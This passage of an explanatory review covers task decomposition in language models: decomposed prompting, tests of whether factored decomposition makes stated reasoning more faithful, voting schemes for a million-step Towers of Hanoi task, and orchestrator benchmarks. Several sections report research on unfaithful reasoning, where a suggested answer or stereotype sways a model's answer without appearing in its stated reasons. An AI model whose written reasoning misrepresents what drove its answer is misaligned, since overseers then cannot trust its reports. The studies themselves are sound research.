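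*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al., 2022) gives each kind of subproblem its own prompt, called a handler. To find the initials of "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another picks the first letter of each word, and a third joins the letters. The paper compares handlers to functions in a software library, which a programmer can debug or replace separately. For instance, GPT-3 was bad at finding the letter at a given position in a word, so Khot and colleagues split that job between two simpler handlers, one that lists the letters with their positions and one that selects from the list.

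People wrote the example decompositions for both methods, and some newer systems still depend on human-written examples. For each benchmark in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), the researchers made up two or three tasks, wrote down how they would solve them, and turned these notes into five to ten example decompositions.

### One context or several

A model's written steps are a poor guide to an error if the model didn't rely on them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether breaking a question into subquestions makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how it actually reached its answer.

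They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in a single context, which also contains the original question. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context. Suppose the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. One call to the model gives the year for The Shins (1996) and another gives the year for Paramore (2004), and neither call includes the original question. A final call receives the original question and both answers.

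Separate contexts hide information, much as Parnas recommended for software. If a user adds "I think the answer is no", that opinion can influence every step when a model works in a single context, but the separate calls that look up the years don't receive it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used three main tests of faithfulness. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy showed that the suggestion had influenced the answer without being acknowledged.

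| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, did best on all three tests but was about four points less accurate than chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% when it saw examples but wrote no reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only a third of chain of thought's improvement over that baseline. Accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

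When the model wrote subquestions in one context, its answers depended more on the written steps than under chain of thought, but a wrong suggestion also influenced them more. The protection against suggestions therefore came from separating the contexts. The test with inserted mistakes is hard to interpret because a model that notices and corrects a mistake looks as if it is ignoring its reasoning.

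Factored decomposition still lost nine points after a wrong suggestion. The model can see the suggestion both when it chooses the subquestions and when it combines the answers, so the suggestion can affect either step. These results come from four sets of multiple-choice questions and one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

Newer models have benefited less from factored decomposition. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried it on three open models with 9 to 27 billion weights, using questions that invite stereotypes. In one question, two women speak on a panel, one of them uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say who knew her material. The researchers changed one fact at a time and measured how much the answers changed. They then calculated how closely these effects matched how often the model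 gave each fact as a reason.

Factored decomposition raised this correlation from 0.78 to 0.83, 0.73 to 0.78 and 0.62 to 0.72 in the three models, but the margins of error overlapped widely. In the largest model, 12 facts influenced the answers much more than the explanations implied, and factored decomposition did not reduce that number. Deleting every fact the model hadn't given as a reason, then asking again, reduced the number to six. Luo and colleagues point out that the model sees the full question when it chooses its subquestions, so a stereotype can influence which ones it asks.

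This experiment used different biases and measures from the 2023 one, and much larger models might behave differently. For ordinary chains of thought, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that larger models tend to reason more faithfully, but that 15% to 25% of the reasoning traces were unfaithful even in the strongest models it covered.

### A million steps without an error

Decomposition can also make a system more reliable, whether or not anyone reads the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of getting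 them all right.

Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to the model for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. If p is above one half and the errors are independent, the vote gets a step right with probability

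P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and gets all s steps right with probability Pˢ. For p = 0.999 and 20 disks, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. To reach a target probability t, the lead has to be at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the system needs a lead of three votes if the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, four if it gets one in 100 wrong and eight if it gets one in ten wrong. The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At one error in 1,000, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four.

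Voting works best on small steps because it depends on correct answers matching exactly. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves with the same error rate per move, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, so a vote would rarely include two correct answers.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, solved the whole puzzle without an error when each move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. Errors in individual answers were not perfectly independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which made the model less likely to repeat the same mistake.

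But Meyerson and colleagues knew the decomposition beforehand. They put the strategy in every prompt and defined a step as one move. They say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can think of one, and they describe finding the best decomposition automatically as an open question. In early experiments, they also let models choose how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. The results were promising, but people already know how to divide that task too.

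The puzzle also has an unusually clear standard for intermediate outputs. Given the strategy, each position has one correct next move, so a program could find the first error immediately. The captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied had no such standard. *LEAD* (2026) finds that, even on puzzles, a system that runs each step in isolation cannot recover from an early mistake. The system does better with somewhat less separation, when it looks a few steps ahead and keeps enough context to correct errors.

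### When models choose the subproblems

In many systems, a model called an orchestrator now divides the task, creates other agents and gives them subtasks. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten orchestrators on 400 examples of eight tasks, including writing survey articles, searching the web and finding the causes of software failures. The orchestrator could not do the work itself, so it had to divide the task, choose a model for each agent and combine the agents' results.

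The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 out of 100, while single agents averaged between 17.9 and 24.4. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of dividing the task, because the single agents were cheaper models and spent less. A fairer test used Claude Haiku 4.5 both as the orchestrator and as a single agent with the same budget. The orchestrated team did better at reading many documents, writing long texts and searching the web, but not at diagnosing software failures, where it scored 2 out of 100. Even in this test, some of the improvement may come from the orchestrator's access to five other models, not from how it divided the work.

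Gao and colleagues also gave the orchestrator notes from earlier runs, which raised GPT-5.4's scores on all four tasks they tried. Removing the notes on which models were good at which jobs lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, while removing the notes on how to divide and organize the work lowered them by 1.2. The notes did not always transfer between tasks. Notes from a task that involved reading many documents lowered Haiku's score on web searches from 19.1 to 11.4.

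Other work also judges decompositions by whether the system succeeds:

- In *LAGO* (2026), turning off decomposition cost a system four solved tasks out of 50, and the paper concludes that its value depends on the task and the model.
- *StructRL* (2026) trains robots on subtasks that a language model writes. They succeeded 49.1% of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the subtasks and 45.7% when a much smaller model did. Both versions used a decomposition, so the difference shows only that its quality matters.
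- Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested systems that call a language model on parts of a long text. One level of division helped on complex tasks, but letting those calls divide their parts again lowered accuracy, and in one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

Developers also train orchestrators to succeed. The stated objective of *AOrchestra* (2026) is to complete the task and, optionally, to limit the cost. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained an orchestrator that can create up to 100 agents. They rewarded it for performance, and also for working in parallel and for finishing, though they phased out those last two rewards. None of these rewards requires the subtasks to make sense to a person.

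A few evaluations examine the division itself. SwarmBench has a language model score each decomposition from 0 to 100, using criteria such as whether the subproblems overlap and whether they match the real structure of the task. These scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human annotator's scores. But the model and the annotator can both be wrong about a task that nobody understands well.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares a model's decompositions with reference versions that people have checked, and concludes that strong open models usually produce usable ones. This method needs a reference, so it works only for tasks that people can already divide. *STaD* (2026) needs no reference. It gives a model the intermediate steps and their answers, without the original question, and checks whether the model can reach the final answer. The model succeeded on 99%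 of hard mathematics problems and 88% of school ones. This shows that the steps contain enough information to reach the answer, but other steps might work equally well, and the test does not show which steps a model used to solve the original problem.

Language models can therefore propose useful divisions that no person specified, but these experiments don't establish that the models find the right subproblems where people cannot. A higher success rate is good evidence that a division helps the system. Testing whether the division also explains an answer requires changing an intermediate result and checking whether the final answer changes accordingly, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did.

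### What a written division leaves undivided

Even when a task is faithfully divided into subquestions, the network that answers them is still monolithic. If it gives the wrong year for The Shins in one answer, a person can see which answer is wrong, but not why the network gave it.

The steps may also share all their weights. In factored decomposition and in the Hanoi system, the same model makes every call, so one weakness can cause errors in many steps. Retraining the model to correct one step could change its answers in all the others. Changing the prompt for the faulty step is safer, as is replacing that step with ordinary software. Khot and colleagues, for example, used a search engine to find documents.
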